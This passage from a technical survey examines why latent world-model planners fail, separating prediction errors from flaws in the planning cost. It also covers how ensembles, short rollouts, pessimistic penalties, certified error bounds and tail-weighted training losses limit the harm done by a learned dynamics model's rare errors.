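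Prediction errors still matter with a better cost. Singh first trained the learned cost on latent states of real images, but the planner applies it to predicted states, which raised the cost's error by 3% with the corrected model and by 74% with the released one. Including predicted states in the training reduced the 74% increase to 11%, but planning with the released model still reached only 34% of the goals.

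### Exact predictions with the old cost

Changing the cost eliminated nearly all the failures, even though the predictor still had all its rare errors. This is strong evidence against tail error as the cause, although the new cost might have worked by steering the planner away from the inputs on which the predictor fails.

*Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (You, Tao and colleagues, 2026) closes this gap with the opposite experiment, which keeps the old cost function and removes the prediction errors. It runs every candidate plan in the real simulator and encodes the resulting image. The paper also introduces its own cost function, which links 5,000 recorded latent states to their near neighbours and measures the shortest route through these links. Latent states seem to lie near a curved surface, so two of them can be close in a straight line but far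 apart along the surface, like points on neighbouring turns of a coiled rope.

For 100 TwoRoom episodes with goals 75 steps away, the success rates were:

| Planning cost | Learned predictor | Exact simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Straight-line latent distance | 24% | 19% |
| Shortest route through recorded states | 94% | 100% |

With the old cost, removing all prediction errors, both rare and common, did not help. The planning objective is therefore the main cause of failure on this task, and rare errors explain a small share of the failures. With the new cost, the agent got stuck against the wall beside the doorway in 6 episodes when it used the learned predictor, and planning with exact predictions solved all 6.

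You et al. also tested whether their cost helped only by keeping predictions close to recorded data. On a larger set of episodes, a version with the same penalty for straying from the data, but with straight-line distances between recorded states, reached 41%, compared with 27% for the original cost and 95% for their full cost.

With the old cost, replacing the learned predictor with the simulator's exact predictions lowered success at 25 steps from 92% to 84%. The learned predictor had succeeded in 11 of the 16 cases where the simulator failed. In those 11, the agent using the simulator stopped beside the doorway, where moving towards the goal would at first have raised the true cost. You et al. suggest that the learned predictor's errors may have made the right move's cost look lower than it was. If so, a less accurate model can plan better because its errors happen to offset a flaw in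 the cost.

Other work on TwoRoom supports the same conclusion. *World Model Control by Trajectory Reachability Models* (2026) had already criticised latent distance after the original planner solved only 1.7% of a set of distance-controlled episodes. In *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), most planners had nearly perfect success on goals 25 steps away once they used a learned value function. The selection effect, in which a longer search finds plans with inflated predicted scores, was small on TwoRoom. Tian and colleagues found that LeWorldModel's final plan failed on 12 of the 165 problems (7%) that an earlier plan had solved, compared with 47% on Reacher, a robot-arm task.

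A planner can also fail by scoring the wrong step of a plan. Vesessook and Yang studied planners that score the end of a plan but execute only its first part, in *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data*. Scoring the last executed step instead fixed planning in TwoRoom and in PushT, a task in which the agent pushes a T-shaped block. This mismatch can't explain Singh's results, because Singh's planner executed each plan in full.

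### Tasks where prediction errors are to blame

The same diagnosis gives different results on other tasks. *Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) checked whether the planner's cost function gave a known solution a lower cost than the plan that had failed. It did in 29 of 34 failures on PushT with DINO-WM, which means the search had missed a plan that the planner would have chosen. A more accurate model would therefore not have been the obvious remedy.

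On Metaworld, a set of robot-arm tasks, the cost function ranked the failing plan at least as highly as the solution. When Jia and colleagues then applied it to the real outcomes of plans, it scored a successful plan better than a failed one 94% of the time. With predicted outcomes, that fell to 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Prediction errors therefore cause the misranking here, but they are hardly rare if they make the scores almost useless across plans.

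Mean squared error can also be dominated by errors that matter little to the planner, which only has to compare plans from the same starting state. Min, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, split the error over a set of plans into two parts:

mean squared error = (error in the average outcome)² + mean squared error in each plan's difference from that average

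If the model shifts every outcome by the same amount, only the error in the average outcome grows, and the ranking of plans may hardly change. This error was larger than the error in the differences between outcomes in 14 of 16 combinations of model and task. Yet in 6 of those 14, replacing the predicted differences with the true ones improved the ranking more than correcting the average did, even though it left more total error.

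In a separate experiment with LeWorldModel, correcting the average error worked better on two tasks, so the smaller part of the error is not always the one to fix. Shifting every predicted outcome by the same amount can change which one is closest to the goal. For example, if the goal is at 0 and two plans end at 1 and −2, the first plan ends closer. Adding 2 to both outcomes moves them to 3 and 0, which makes the second plan look closer.

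### Errors in the variables that matter

A controlled experiment can hold total error constant and change only which parts of the state it affects. In *Not All Errors Matter*, Wang, Fan and Huang (2026) built a small grid world in which an agent must pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. Six of the 12 numbers in the state matter for the task, such as the agent's position and whether it carries the key. The other six describe a colour, a flickering bit and two moving distractions.

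They made 48 models by adding different amounts of noise to the true dynamics of the relevant and irrelevant variables, and trained seven more from data. Across all 55 models, planning success had a rank correlation of only −0.25 with total error, but −0.84 with error in the relevant variables. A correlation of −1 would mean that more error always went with less success. Two of the models had total errors of 0.151 and 0.152 but succeeded 97% and 37% of the time. The first had noise only in the irrelevant variables.

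The task determines which variables are relevant. In a second task, the colour determined which of two goals was safe. A model with noise in the colour succeeded 82% of the time, down from 97% in the first task. A model with noise in the flickering bit stayed at 97%, although its total error was slightly higher.

The planner in this experiment ignored the irrelevant variables by design, so noise in them could not affect its choices. The result proves that total error can hide a decisive difference, but it does not show how often this happens with ordinary models. Neither measure reliably ranked the seven learned models by planning success. One model trained only on the relevant variables had the lowest error on them but succeeded only 4% of the time, because its rollouts drifted away from its training data.

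One learned model did fail because of a rare event. Wang and colleagues trained it on 12,000 random transitions, few of which included picking up the key. When the agent reached the key, the model predicted a value of 0.19 for carrying it. The true value was 1, and the door required at least 0.5. The model therefore predicted that every plan through the door would fail, and the agent never reached the goal. The model's total error matched that of models that succeeded 97% of the time.

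This resembles the cart's wall, since the event is rare in the data but part of every successful run. Training on a more balanced data set, with more weight on key pickups and door openings, cut the error on those events to a third. The success rate was 79%, compared with 75% without the extra weight, a difference well within the margin of error.

### The gap between predicted and true plan cost

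What would a measure of error have to capture to guarantee good planning? You, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models*, argue that it is the difference between a plan's predicted and true cost. Suppose this difference is at most g for every candidate plan. The planner picks the plan with the lowest predicted cost, so

true cost of chosen plan ≤ its predicted cost + g

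≤ predicted cost of best plan + g

≤ true cost of best plan + 2g

If two plans have true costs of 10 and 13 but the model predicts 12 and 11, then g is 2. The planner picks the second plan, whose true cost is 3 higher than the first plan's. This difference is within the limit of 4.

This is a worst-case guarantee over the costs of candidate plans rather than over individual transitions. It can be very loose. For example, adding 100 to every predicted cost makes g large without changing the planner's choice. A tighter version limits the loss to the amount by which the model overestimates the best plan's cost plus the amount by which it underestimates the chosen plan's cost. Overestimating the best plan's cost can therefore matter too, although You et al. conclude that only underestimates do.

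Accurate rollouts do keep the gap small if the cost changes smoothly with the predicted states. *Predictive but Not Plannable* (2026) proves that, in this case, the gap for a plan is at most a constant times the rollout error on that plan. This bound is small only when the rollouts are accurate on the plans that the planner considers, and a low average error on recorded actions does not ensure that.

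In experiments by You and colleagues, three PushT models that differed only in their random seed had similar validation losses, between 0.0089 and 0.0103, but success rates from 78% to 92%. Across all runs, the rank correlation between validation loss and success was 0.024. A score for rollout accuracy on states the planner could reach had a correlation of 0.62 with success. However, the experiments used only three seeds per setting, and choosing models by this score worked no better than choosing them by measured success.

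Their theorem also leaves out the main problem in TwoRoom. They define a plan's true cost as the latent distance between its real outcome and the goal. With an exact simulator, predicted and true cost are then identical and g is zero, yet the planner failed in 81% of the far episodes. The proof works equally well if "true cost" means what the task requires, such as the number of steps still needed to reach the goal. The gap then has two parts:

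predicted cost − task cost = (predicted cost − latent cost of the real outcome) + (latent cost of the real outcome − task cost)

A better dynamics model can reduce only the first part. In TwoRoom, the second part is much larger and would remain even if training removed the predictor's worst errors.

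## Ensembles, short rollouts and pessimism: limiting the damage

A better planning cost solved most of the failures in TwoRoom, but on Metaworld and with the ball and cup, wrong predictions misled the planner. Engineers have several ways to reduce the harm from a bad prediction by changing how the planner or policy uses the model, without changing the model or its training loss.

### Five networks and many particles

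Chua and colleagues called their 2018 method PETS, short for probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling. It works as follows:

1. From the N transitions recorded so far, draw N at random with replacement. Repeat this to get five training sets, a procedure called bootstrapping.
2. Train one network on each set by minimising NLL. Each network outputs a Gaussian over the next state.
3. Sample candidate action sequences with the cross-entropy method.
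4. For each sequence, make many copies of the current state, called particles. Assign each particle to a network and draw its next state from that network's Gaussian, one step after another.
5. Score the sequence by its total reward, averaged over the particles.
6. Execute the first action of the best sequence and replan, as usual in MPC.

Each network's training set leaves out about 37% of the recorded transitions. If the data contain a single collision, each network has a 63% chance of training on it, and the chance that none of the five networks trains on it is 0.7%.

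A particle can either switch to a random network at every step or keep the same one for the whole rollout. Suppose each network makes its own constant error at every step, with a standard deviation of s across networks, and the system neither amplifies nor damps errors. After 25 steps, the spread between particles that keep their networks is about 25s. For particles that switch, it is about 5s, because the errors partly cancel. Keeping the network also separates aleatoric uncertainty, which is the spread among particles from one network, from epistemic uncertainty, which is the difference between networks.

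PETS does not penalise either kind. If one network overstates a plan's return by 50 and the other four are right, the plan's score is still 10 too high.

### What averaging leaves behind

Suppose the predictions of K networks at some input each have variance v, and every pair has correlation ρ. The variance of their average then has K terms of size v and K(K − 1) terms of size ρv, divided by K²:

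variance of the average = (Kv + K(K − 1)ρv) / K² = v(ρ + (1 − ρ)/K)

This formula is usually written as σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/K), but here v replaces σ² to avoid confusion with noise. Adding networks shrinks only the second term. The expected disagreement between the networks, measured as the variance of their predictions around their own average, is v(1 − ρ). The table gives both quantities in units of v.

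| Correlation ρ | Variance of the average, K = 5 | Variance of the average, K very large | Expected disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

Averaging an ensemble's predictions doesn't remove bias that all the networks share, and that bias doesn't show up as disagreement between them.

The straight line through 100 points shows the value and the limits of disagreement. Resampling the points adds about as much variance as the original sampling did, so bootstrapped lines have a correlation of about 0.5. At x = 5, their disagreement is about 0.26 times the noise variance, 13 times its average over the data, which correctly indicates that predictions there are less reliable. Averaging five bootstrapped lines doesn't help, because the average has about 1.2 times the variance of one line fitted to all the points. (Neural networks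 gain more from averaging because it also removes differences due to the random seed.) But if the true line bends at x = 4, the squared bias at x = 5 is 100 times the noise variance, while the disagreement is still only about 0.26 times the noise variance.

### Short rollouts from recorded states

Another precaution is to stop a rollout before its errors grow. *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) introduced model-based policy optimization (MBPO), which uses soft actor-critic, a model-free algorithm, to train a policy on many imagined rollouts of only k steps, each starting from a recorded state. The model is an ensemble like the one in PETS, and a randomly chosen network makes each prediction.

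The length of these branched rollouts doesn't depend on the length of the task. A task may last 1,000 steps, but each rollout can accumulate errors for only k steps.

How long should k be? Janner and colleagues derived a bound on how far the policy's true return can fall below its return in branched rollouts. After collecting terms, it is

2r_max × [γᵏε_π/(1 − γ)² + kε_m/(1 − γ)]

Here r_max is the largest reward per step, ε_π measures how far the policy has moved from the one that collected the data, and ε_m is the model's average error under the new policy. A longer rollout reduces the first term because it follows the new policy for longer, but increases the second because it relies more on the model.

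Extending a rollout from k to k + 1 steps lowers the bound only if γᵏε_π is greater than the model's error, ε_m. With γ = 0.99, the best rollout length is 69 steps if ε_m is half of ε_π, 11 steps if it is nine tenths of ε_π, and zero if it is larger than ε_π.

Janner and colleagues first derived a bound that assumed nothing about how well the model generalises. The model's error under the new policy could then be as large as ε_m + 2ε_π. Because this always exceeds ε_π, the bound was tightest when the model was not used. They then measured how a trained model's error grew as the policy changed. The error grew more slowly with more training data, which justified a smaller error term and rollouts of at least one step.

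When the model misses a bounce, the predicted cart can be about 1 m from the real one 5 steps later and 40 m away after 200 steps, so a short rollout limits the damage. But some rollouts start from a recorded state just in front of the wall, and their first prediction is already wrong.

Very short rollouts can also make a policy short-sighted. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) shows that, in the extreme case, a policy optimised only on the rewards inside the rollout ignores the future entirely. MBPO reduces this risk by learning a value function that estimates later rewards.

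A fixed k also treats the model as equally accurate everywhere. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (Frauenknecht, Eisele and colleagues, 2024) introduces MACURA, which adapts its rollout length to the model's uncertainty. It compares the Gaussians that each pair of networks predicts and stops the rollout when their average disagreement exceeds a threshold. It sets the threshold from the disagreement on the first steps of its rollouts, multiplied by a tunable factor.

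The theory behind MACURA uses a worst-case error, but only over a trusted region of states. The return in the model can exceed the true return by at most an amount proportional to the largest one-step error in that region. This bound is more useful than one based on the largest error over all states, which a single wall can make enormous. The program can't measure the largest error, so it defines the region as the states where the networks disagree little. That works if each network can represent the true dynamics, which the cart's smooth network cannot.

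On most of the simulated robots tested, MACURA learned faster than MBPO and reached a higher return. A high threshold led to model exploitation on the humanoid. A very low threshold also destabilised training, possibly because the few remaining transitions were too similar and the value function overfitted to them.

### Penalties, early stops and a hostile model

Caution matters most in offline reinforcement learning, where a program must learn from a fixed set of recordings. If the policy exploits an error, no new data will correct it. *MOPO* (2020) subtracts a penalty from every predicted reward:

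penalised reward = r(s, a) − λu(s, a)

Here u is an estimate of the model's error at that state and action, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the model predicts a return of 10 for a plan through unfamiliar states and 8 for a plan through familiar ones, with total penalties of 3 and 0.5. The scores are then 7 and 7.5, so the program chooses the familiar plan. If both predictions were right, its return is 2 lower than it would have been with the other plan.

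The paper proves that the learned policy does as well as any policy that stays where u is small, up to an error that depends on u. The proof requires u to be an upper bound on the true error, which nobody can check without knowing the real dynamics. According to *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024), the original experiments used the largest aleatoric uncertainty predicted by any network. That quantity can be high on a slippery track even when the training data cover it well, and it can be low at a wall that never appears in the data. Later work replaced it with measures of disagreement between the networks.

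*MOReL* (2020) divides state-action pairs into known and unknown ones. When a rollout reaches an unknown pair, it receives a reward of −κ and moves to an artificial state called HALT, which it can never leave. Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis (2026), in *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use a simple version of the test for unknown pairs. They stop the rollout if the largest distance between any two networks' predictions exceeds a threshold.

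*Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) treats MOPO and MOReL as similar methods, except that MOPO uses a gradual penalty and MOReL a cutoff. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses a cutoff, but gives zero reward after the stop instead of a large penalty −κ. This difference matters when rewards can be negative. If the cart's reward is minus its distance from the parking spot, zero is the best reward it can get, and a policy could earn it by rushing into unknown states, which the penalty −κ prevents.

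*RAMBO-RL* (2022) trains the policy and the model in turn, without needing an uncertainty estimate. It trains the policy to raise its return in the model, then updates the model to lower that return while still fitting the recorded transitions. These updates can change the model's predictions only slightly where the data determine the outcome. Elsewhere the predictions become pessimistic, and the policy learns to avoid those regions.

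None of these methods makes the model more accurate. MOPO and MOReL leave its predictions unchanged, and RAMBO is designed to distort them, whereas some other methods use an adversary to find and correct errors. If no recording contains a collision, RAMBO may predict some bad outcome near the wall, but it has no way to learn that the cart bounces. The policy might then avoid the wall but fail to park the cart next to it.

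### Choosing the lowest score

A planner with an ensemble can also combine the networks' scores pessimistically. Suppose again that a network overstates the return of one plan in 1,000 by 50 and scores the others correctly, and that a planner searches 1,000 plans. The table gives the chance that at least one plan's score is too high, and by how much.

| Score for each plan | Five networks err independently | Five networks err on the same plans |
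|---|---|---|
| One network's prediction | 63%, by 50 | 63%, by 50 |
| Mean of five | 99%, usually by 10 | 63%, by 50 |
| Highest of five | 99%, by 50 | 63%, by 50 |
| Median of five | 0.001%, by 50 | 63%, by 50 |
| Lowest of five | Almost 0 | 63%, by 50 |

If the networks' errors are independent, taking the median or lowest of their scores almost eliminates exploitation, while taking the highest makes it worse. None of these choices helps if the networks share their errors.

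*Model-Based Online Decision Making via Generative Trajectory Planning* (2026) tested this choice with five dynamics networks and a planner that draws candidate plans from a generative model. By default, the planner trains its value function on the median score but acts on the highest of the five scores, which encourages it to try plans that score well under at least one network. These settings did badly on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot whose episodes end early if it becomes unstable. Acting on the median and training on the lowest score improved the return substantially. The paper attributes the poor default results to the planner choosing plans that scored well under only one network, with small errors then ending the episode.

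In a separate test on the walker robot, the full method earned an average return of 5,546 over five seeds, compared with 1,998 when it used one dynamics network instead of five. Using one network also removed the disagreement that guides the method's exploration, so the gap doesn't measure only the protection against model exploitation.

Herremans and colleagues added pessimism after training by giving an ordinary MBPO agent an MPC planner. The planner shifts each predicted state a small distance in the direction that most reduces its estimated value, so it searches for actions that still work when every step turns out slightly worse than predicted. When they changed properties of the simulated robots, such as torso mass, friction or damping, returns fell less than with the original policy.

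The method worked only with the MOReL-style cutoff. On Reacher, the robot-arm task, the planner without the cutoff did worse than the original policy because searching for bad outcomes had pushed the rollouts into states where the model was unreliable. Even with the cutoff, the model's error on Hopper exploded in rollouts of more than 70 steps, so Herremans and colleagues stopped at 40.

The size of the shift also limits the protection. Performance on Hopper was good for several radii up to 0.075 but declined at 0.12. Small shifts can cover modest errors in friction or mass, but they would not cover a missed bounce, which makes the cart's velocity wrong by 2 m/s.

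### When disagreement is a poor warning

*Learning from World Feedback* (Wang, 2026) found that a penalty on disagreement can fail to prevent collisions. A simulated robot with a 32-beam distance sensor crossed a 10-metre square containing eight fixed and four moving obstacles. An MPC planner compared 50 plans of ten steps each. Wang added different risk terms to the planner's cost function and ran 200 episodes with each. The table gives the share of episodes that ended in a collision.

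| Risk term | Weight 0 | Weight 1 | Weight 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement of the dynamics models | 26% | 30% | 34% |
| Collision probability from a separate network | 26% | 16% | 14% |
| Predicted time to collision | 26% | 12% | 11% |
| Smallest predicted distance to an obstacle | 26% | 4% | 1% |

Disagreement correlated only weakly with closeness to an obstacle (0.108). The correlation was −0.06 near moving obstacles, because the models could predict an obstacle's motion well once the robot had observed it. Disagreement was often high in open areas with little data, so the penalty could push the robot out of those areas and towards obstacles.

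The evidence that the penalty caused harm is weaker than the evidence that it did not help. If the two groups of 200 episodes each are treated as independent, the rise from 52 collisions to 68 has a p-value of about 0.08. Wang used the same starting positions for every setting, which allows a more sensitive test, but Wang reports such a test only for the comparison with the collision network.

The planner's cost function matters more. Apart from any risk term, it included the distance to the goal and the size of the actions, but not collisions. Even a planner with perfect predictions would have driven through obstacles if that brought it closer to the goal. MOPO, in contrast, adds its penalty to a reward that already reflects what the task requires. Wang's experiment shows that disagreement is a bad substitute for a missing collision cost, but it is weaker evidence on whether disagreement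 prevents exploitation when the cost function is right. More data hardly helped the robot either, as one would expect if the cost function was at fault. Going from 25 to 400 recorded episodes cut one model's error from 3.42 to 1.01, but collisions only from 16% to 14%.

In the same study, using an ensemble reduced prediction error but led to more collisions. Averaging three networks that each corrected a simple physics model gave a mean squared error of 0.90, compared with 1.18 for one such network and 1.47 for a network without built-in physics. When the planner used the ensemble, it collided in 38% of episodes, compared with 18% for the single physics-based network and 14% for the network without built-in physics. Wang doesn't identify the cause, but poor calibration is an unlikely explanation because all the models' uncertainty estimates were reasonably well calibrated.

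Wang limits these conclusions to tasks in which the robot can't observe the full state and the cost function changes abruptly. Disagreement penalties work better when the robot can observe the full state and the dynamics are smooth.

In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) found a different problem in the recurrent latent models that Dreamer uses. They trained models on four simulated control tasks, with five seeds each, and measured uncertainty as the disagreement among five networks that predicted the next latent state. For each model, they picked ten starting states with high disagreement and ten with low, then ran 50-step imagined rollouts from them. They measured the error by comparing the decoded body positions with those produced by the same actions in the simulator.

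In rollouts from unfamiliar states, disagreement between the networks started high but soon fell to the level seen from familiar states, even though the error stayed high. The rollouts seemed to drift towards parts of the latent space that were common in the training data, where the networks' predictions were similar but no longer matched what the robot was doing. The models also systematically overestimated rewards, perhaps because the states familiar from a trained policy are mostly successful ones.

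By contrast, when an ensemble predicted the physical state, its rollout from an unfamiliar state became unstable, and the disagreement among its members rose along with its error. A program could have detected and stopped that rollout.

Disagreement may have fallen partly because of how the starting states were selected, since extreme values tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. The selection can't explain the rollouts from familiar states, where errors grew while disagreement stayed low. Berger and colleagues describe the drift as an observation rather than a firm conclusion, because their evidence for it is two-dimensional plots of example rollouts.

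Given these results, a MOPO-style penalty would penalize the first few steps of an unfamiliar rollout, then shrink almost to zero. A rule that permanently stops a rollout when disagreement first becomes high would still stop that one. Neither method would detect the errors that build up in rollouts that start from familiar states.

### Results on real robots

Disagreement has worked much better with models of the physical state. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2026) describes Infoprop, which applies two limits to each rollout. The rollout stops if disagreement at one step is too high, as in MACURA, or if the uncertainty accumulated since the start is too high. The second limit stops rollouts in which every step looks acceptable but small errors add up.

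Infoprop also corrects the predictions. When a randomly chosen network makes each prediction, as in MBPO, the differences between networks look like randomness in the environment, and the rollouts spread out too much. Infoprop instead treats the networks as noisy measurements of the same true distribution and combines them, giving more weight to the more precise ones. In a simple simulated example, the spread of the resulting rollouts closely matched the real spread.

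A group at RWTH Aachen University used this method to teach the Mini Wheelbot, a small, unstable unicycle robot, to race. The robot collected data, a computer cluster retrained the ensemble and used its predictions to improve the policy, and the robot then tried the new policy. After 11 minutes of real driving, the learned policy substantially outperformed a conventional nonlinear MPC controller. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) reports success on real robots after training only on recorded data, with a MOPO-style penalty on epistemic uncertainty.

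Frauenknecht and colleagues also describe a safety filter trained inside the ensemble. Before the robot acts, the filter replaces any action that is likely to lead to a failure or to a state where the model is uncertain. The filter does not strictly guarantee safety, but during training it reduced failures by a factor of about 100 compared with methods that only limit the average number of failures.

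These successes show that disagreement can be useful on real machines with contact and fast dynamics, though the results come from the methods' own developers. The racing result compares a complete learning system with a conventional controller, so it doesn't show how much the uncertainty limits contributed. Infoprop also assumes that the ensemble is unbiased wherever its networks agree, which may not be true of the cart's smooth networks at the wall.

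### Caution and new data

When a robot can still collect data, too much caution prevents the model from improving. MACURA therefore adds random variation to the robot's real actions, even though it restricts imagined rollouts. Without that variation, its performance on the humanoid fell substantially. The generative planner similarly chooses actions using optimistic scores on most tasks and uses pessimism only to train its value function. The safety filter for real robots becomes less restrictive as new data enlarge the region where the networks agree.

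The cart must also be allowed to enter regions where the networks' predictions disagree. If the planner avoids the wall because of that disagreement, the cart will never record a bounce, and the model will stay wrong about the wall however long the cart runs.

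## Adding the largest errors to the training loss

Short rollouts and pessimistic scores limit the damage from a bad prediction without changing the model. An engineer can instead give the largest errors more weight in the training loss. Mathiesen, Vertovec and colleagues (2025) did this in *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics*, then proved an upper bound on the remaining errors.

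They start from a system with known equations f and train a network N to imitate it, because a network made of straight-line pieces is easier to analyse than nonlinear equations. For each batch of inputs, training minimises

average of ‖f(x) − N(x)‖₂ + 0.001 × maximum of ‖f(x) − N(x)‖∞

The first norm is the ordinary length of the error vector and the second is its largest coordinate.

In a batch of 4,096 inputs, each error has a weight of 1/4,096, or about 0.00024, in the average. The maximum term adds 0.001 for the worst input, so even this small factor gives that input about five times the influence of any other if the network has a single output. Mathiesen and colleagues write that the term greatly improves sample efficiency, but all the networks in their results used it, so the results don't show how much it helped.

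### Proving a bound over the whole domain

A test set always leaves gaps between its points. To cover the gaps, Mathiesen and colleagues divide the range of inputs into boxes and check each one:

1. Approximate f by a straight line (or a flat plane) through its value at the centre of the box, and calculate how far f can depart from it inside the box.
2. Use a solver called Marabou to search the box for an input where the network is so far from the line that its error might exceed a chosen limit ε.
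3. If no such input exists, certify the box.
4. If the solver finds one, compute the true error there. If it exceeds ε, record a counterexample. Otherwise the straight line was too crude, so split the box and check both halves.

One of the systems is a water tank whose level x changes at the rate 1.5 − √x. Between x = 0.9 and x = 1.1, the linear approximation is 0.5 − 0.5(x − 1), and the true rate is above it by at most 0.0015. With ε = 0.007, the network passes if it stays within 0.0055 of the line. The curve bends more sharply near x = 0.1, so a box there with the same margin has to be about a fifth as wide.

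The method certified the whole domain for all ten systems in the main comparison, using networks with three layers of 64 neurons. The largest system, a spacecraft with five state variables and two controls, took 95 seconds on a desktop computer. An older solver that works directly with the nonlinear equations exceeded a one-hour limit on eight of the ten systems.

Planners can use a certified ε as the largest one-step error in the standard bound on rollout error. An engineer can treat the true system as the network plus a disturbance of at most ε at every step, and choose plans that work for any such disturbance. The guarantee holds only while the rollout stays in the certified domain.

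### Known equations and logged data

Knowing f makes every part of this method easier. The training program drew a fresh batch at random from the whole domain in each of 50,000 iterations, about 205 million inputs in total, so no region was missing from the data, although in seven dimensions that is only as dense as a grid with 15 points along each axis. The outputs had no noise, so the largest error in a batch always came from the network. The equations also gave limits on how much f could curve between samples.

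A robot's log has none of these advantages. It covers only the states that some policy visited, its measurements are noisy, and it contains no information about what happens between recorded points. Mathiesen and colleagues note that their method can work without equations if a Lipschitz constant is known, since this limits how much f can change within a box. No such constant exists at the cart's wall, and where one does exist, the method needs a lot of data. If the constant is 1 and ε is 0.05, boxes can be at most 0.1 wide, so a domain with sides of length 1 needs a noise-free measurement in each of 10,000 boxes in four dimensions and 10 million in seven.

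One of their experiments did train a model on recorded data, using 10,500 trajectories from a simple system with two state variables. The model predicted 50 future states from a starting state. Its mean squared error on validation data was 0.002, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.045, well inside the tolerance of 0.1. The method certified 99.03% of the domain and found 29 violations, all from two starting states. The share of bad starting states may be smaller than the uncertified 0.97%, because a single violation leaves its whole box uncertified. Again, the average error was low despite larger errors in some predictions, but finding those errors required the exact solution of the system's equations.

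The reference can also be another network. In a further test, Mathiesen and colleagues compared a small network with a much larger one trained on trajectories from a chaotic system. The check took 89 hours and used 3.5 million boxes, with a loose tolerance of 0.6. Such a certificate bounds the difference between the two networks, but not the large network's error relative to the real system.

Logged data allow a weaker guarantee. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) uses conformal prediction, which uses the errors on held-out data to set a margin that new errors should stay within with a chosen probability. The margin is valid for new data that resemble the held-out data, but a planner's queries may not resemble them.

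### Two models of the cart

Training that reduces a model's largest error can increase its error elsewhere, as two invented models of the cart illustrate. Model A, from the worked example, has an error of 0.05 m/s normally and 2 m/s at the wall (1% of the data). Model B has an error of 0.25 m/s everywhere.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 0.0425 | 0.0625 |
| Mean absolute error | 0.07 | 0.25 |
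| Maximum absolute error | 2 | 0.25 |
| Mean squared error + 0.02 × maximum | 0.0825 | 0.0675 |
| CVaR of squared error at 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.0625 |
| Typical error after 50 steps without contact | 0.35 | 1.8 |

A has the lower mean squared error. Adding λ times the maximum absolute error reverses the order when 0.0425 + 2λ exceeds 0.0625 + 0.25λ, or when λ is above about 0.011. If the average uses absolute errors instead of squared ones, as in the loss of Mathiesen and colleagues, λ must exceed 0.10 to reverse the order. No standard value of λ suits every problem.

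The last row of the table shows the drawback of B. If the errors at each step are independent and average zero, the accumulated error grows with the square root of the number of steps. After 50 steps it reaches 0.05 × √50 = 0.35 m/s for A and 0.25 × √50 = 1.8 m/s for B. The cart moves at 1 m/s, so B's long rollouts are useless even in the middle of the track, where they are about as wrong as A's rollouts are after a missed bounce. After five steps, B's error is only 0.56 m/s, so a planner that looks a short way ahead loses less by using B.

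Which model is better also depends on which states the planner queries. B has the lower mean squared error once contacts make up more than 1.5% of the queries. At 20%, the error is 0.80 for A and 0.0625 for B. B may well be the better choice for a cart that must park at the wall, but it is clearly worse for one that shuttles around the middle of the track.

In practice, training computes the maximum over each batch rather than the whole data set, so the loss depends on the batch size. A batch of 256 transitions has a 92% chance of containing a collision, but a batch of 32 has only a 27% chance. With the smaller batches, A's average batch maximum falls from nearly 2 to about 0.6, and λ must be about 0.06 for B to have the lower loss.

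### Minimising only the largest loss

Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler (2016), in *Minimizing the Maximal Loss*, went further and replaced the average loss with the maximum. The choice matters even when some model fits every training example perfectly, and so minimises both, because training stops before it reaches a perfect fit. If rare examples make up 0.5% of the data, a classifier can be wrong on all of them and still have an average error of 0.5%.

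Their algorithm draws half of its examples uniformly and half according to weights that grow with each example's loss. They tested it on face detection with about 274,000 image crops. Ordinary training slowed as the network improved, because at an error rate of 0.13% only one example in 769 was still useful for training, or about one in every 12 batches of 64. Their algorithm classified the whole training set correctly after 30 passes through the data, while ordinary training had not done so after 14,000. The algorithm's test error was 0.14%, compared with 0.35% for ordinary training.

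They also prove that a few rare examples can be enough. Common examples rule out most candidate models, so the rare ones are needed only to distinguish among those that remain. In the cart example, a model would learn how the cart rolls from thousands of ordinary transitions. If it can represent a bounce, it might then need only a handful of bounces to learn how the cart bounces.

The experiment's setup favoured this approach, because Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler first trained a network and discarded every image it misclassified. This guaranteed that a perfect fit existed and probably removed most wrong labels. They acknowledge that a single outlier can make the minimiser of the maximum loss meaningless. One remedy is to train on a random subsample small enough to miss the outliers but large enough to keep some rare examples. In their numerical example, which gives at most a 3% chance of failure,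 the data need about 4,600 rare examples for every outlier. Their other remedy lets training ignore a limited number of examples, but those may include the collisions.

### Training on the tail

CVaR, the average loss over the worst fraction α of the examples, can also serve as the training loss. For the two cart models, CVaR of the squared error is lower for B at any α below about 0.67, so even a mild focus on the largest errors changes which model is chosen.

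*Adaptive Sampling for Stochastic Risk-Averse Learning* (Curi, Jegelka and colleagues, 2019) uses an equivalent definition, in which CVaR at level α is the highest average loss that reweighting the data can produce if no example's weight grows by more than a factor of 1/α. At α = 0.05, the share of collisions can grow from 1% to at most 20%, which is why model A's CVaR equals its average error of 0.80 for a planner that makes a fifth of its queries at the wall. A model with a low CVaR is therefore accurate on average under every reweighting of the recorded transitions within that limit.

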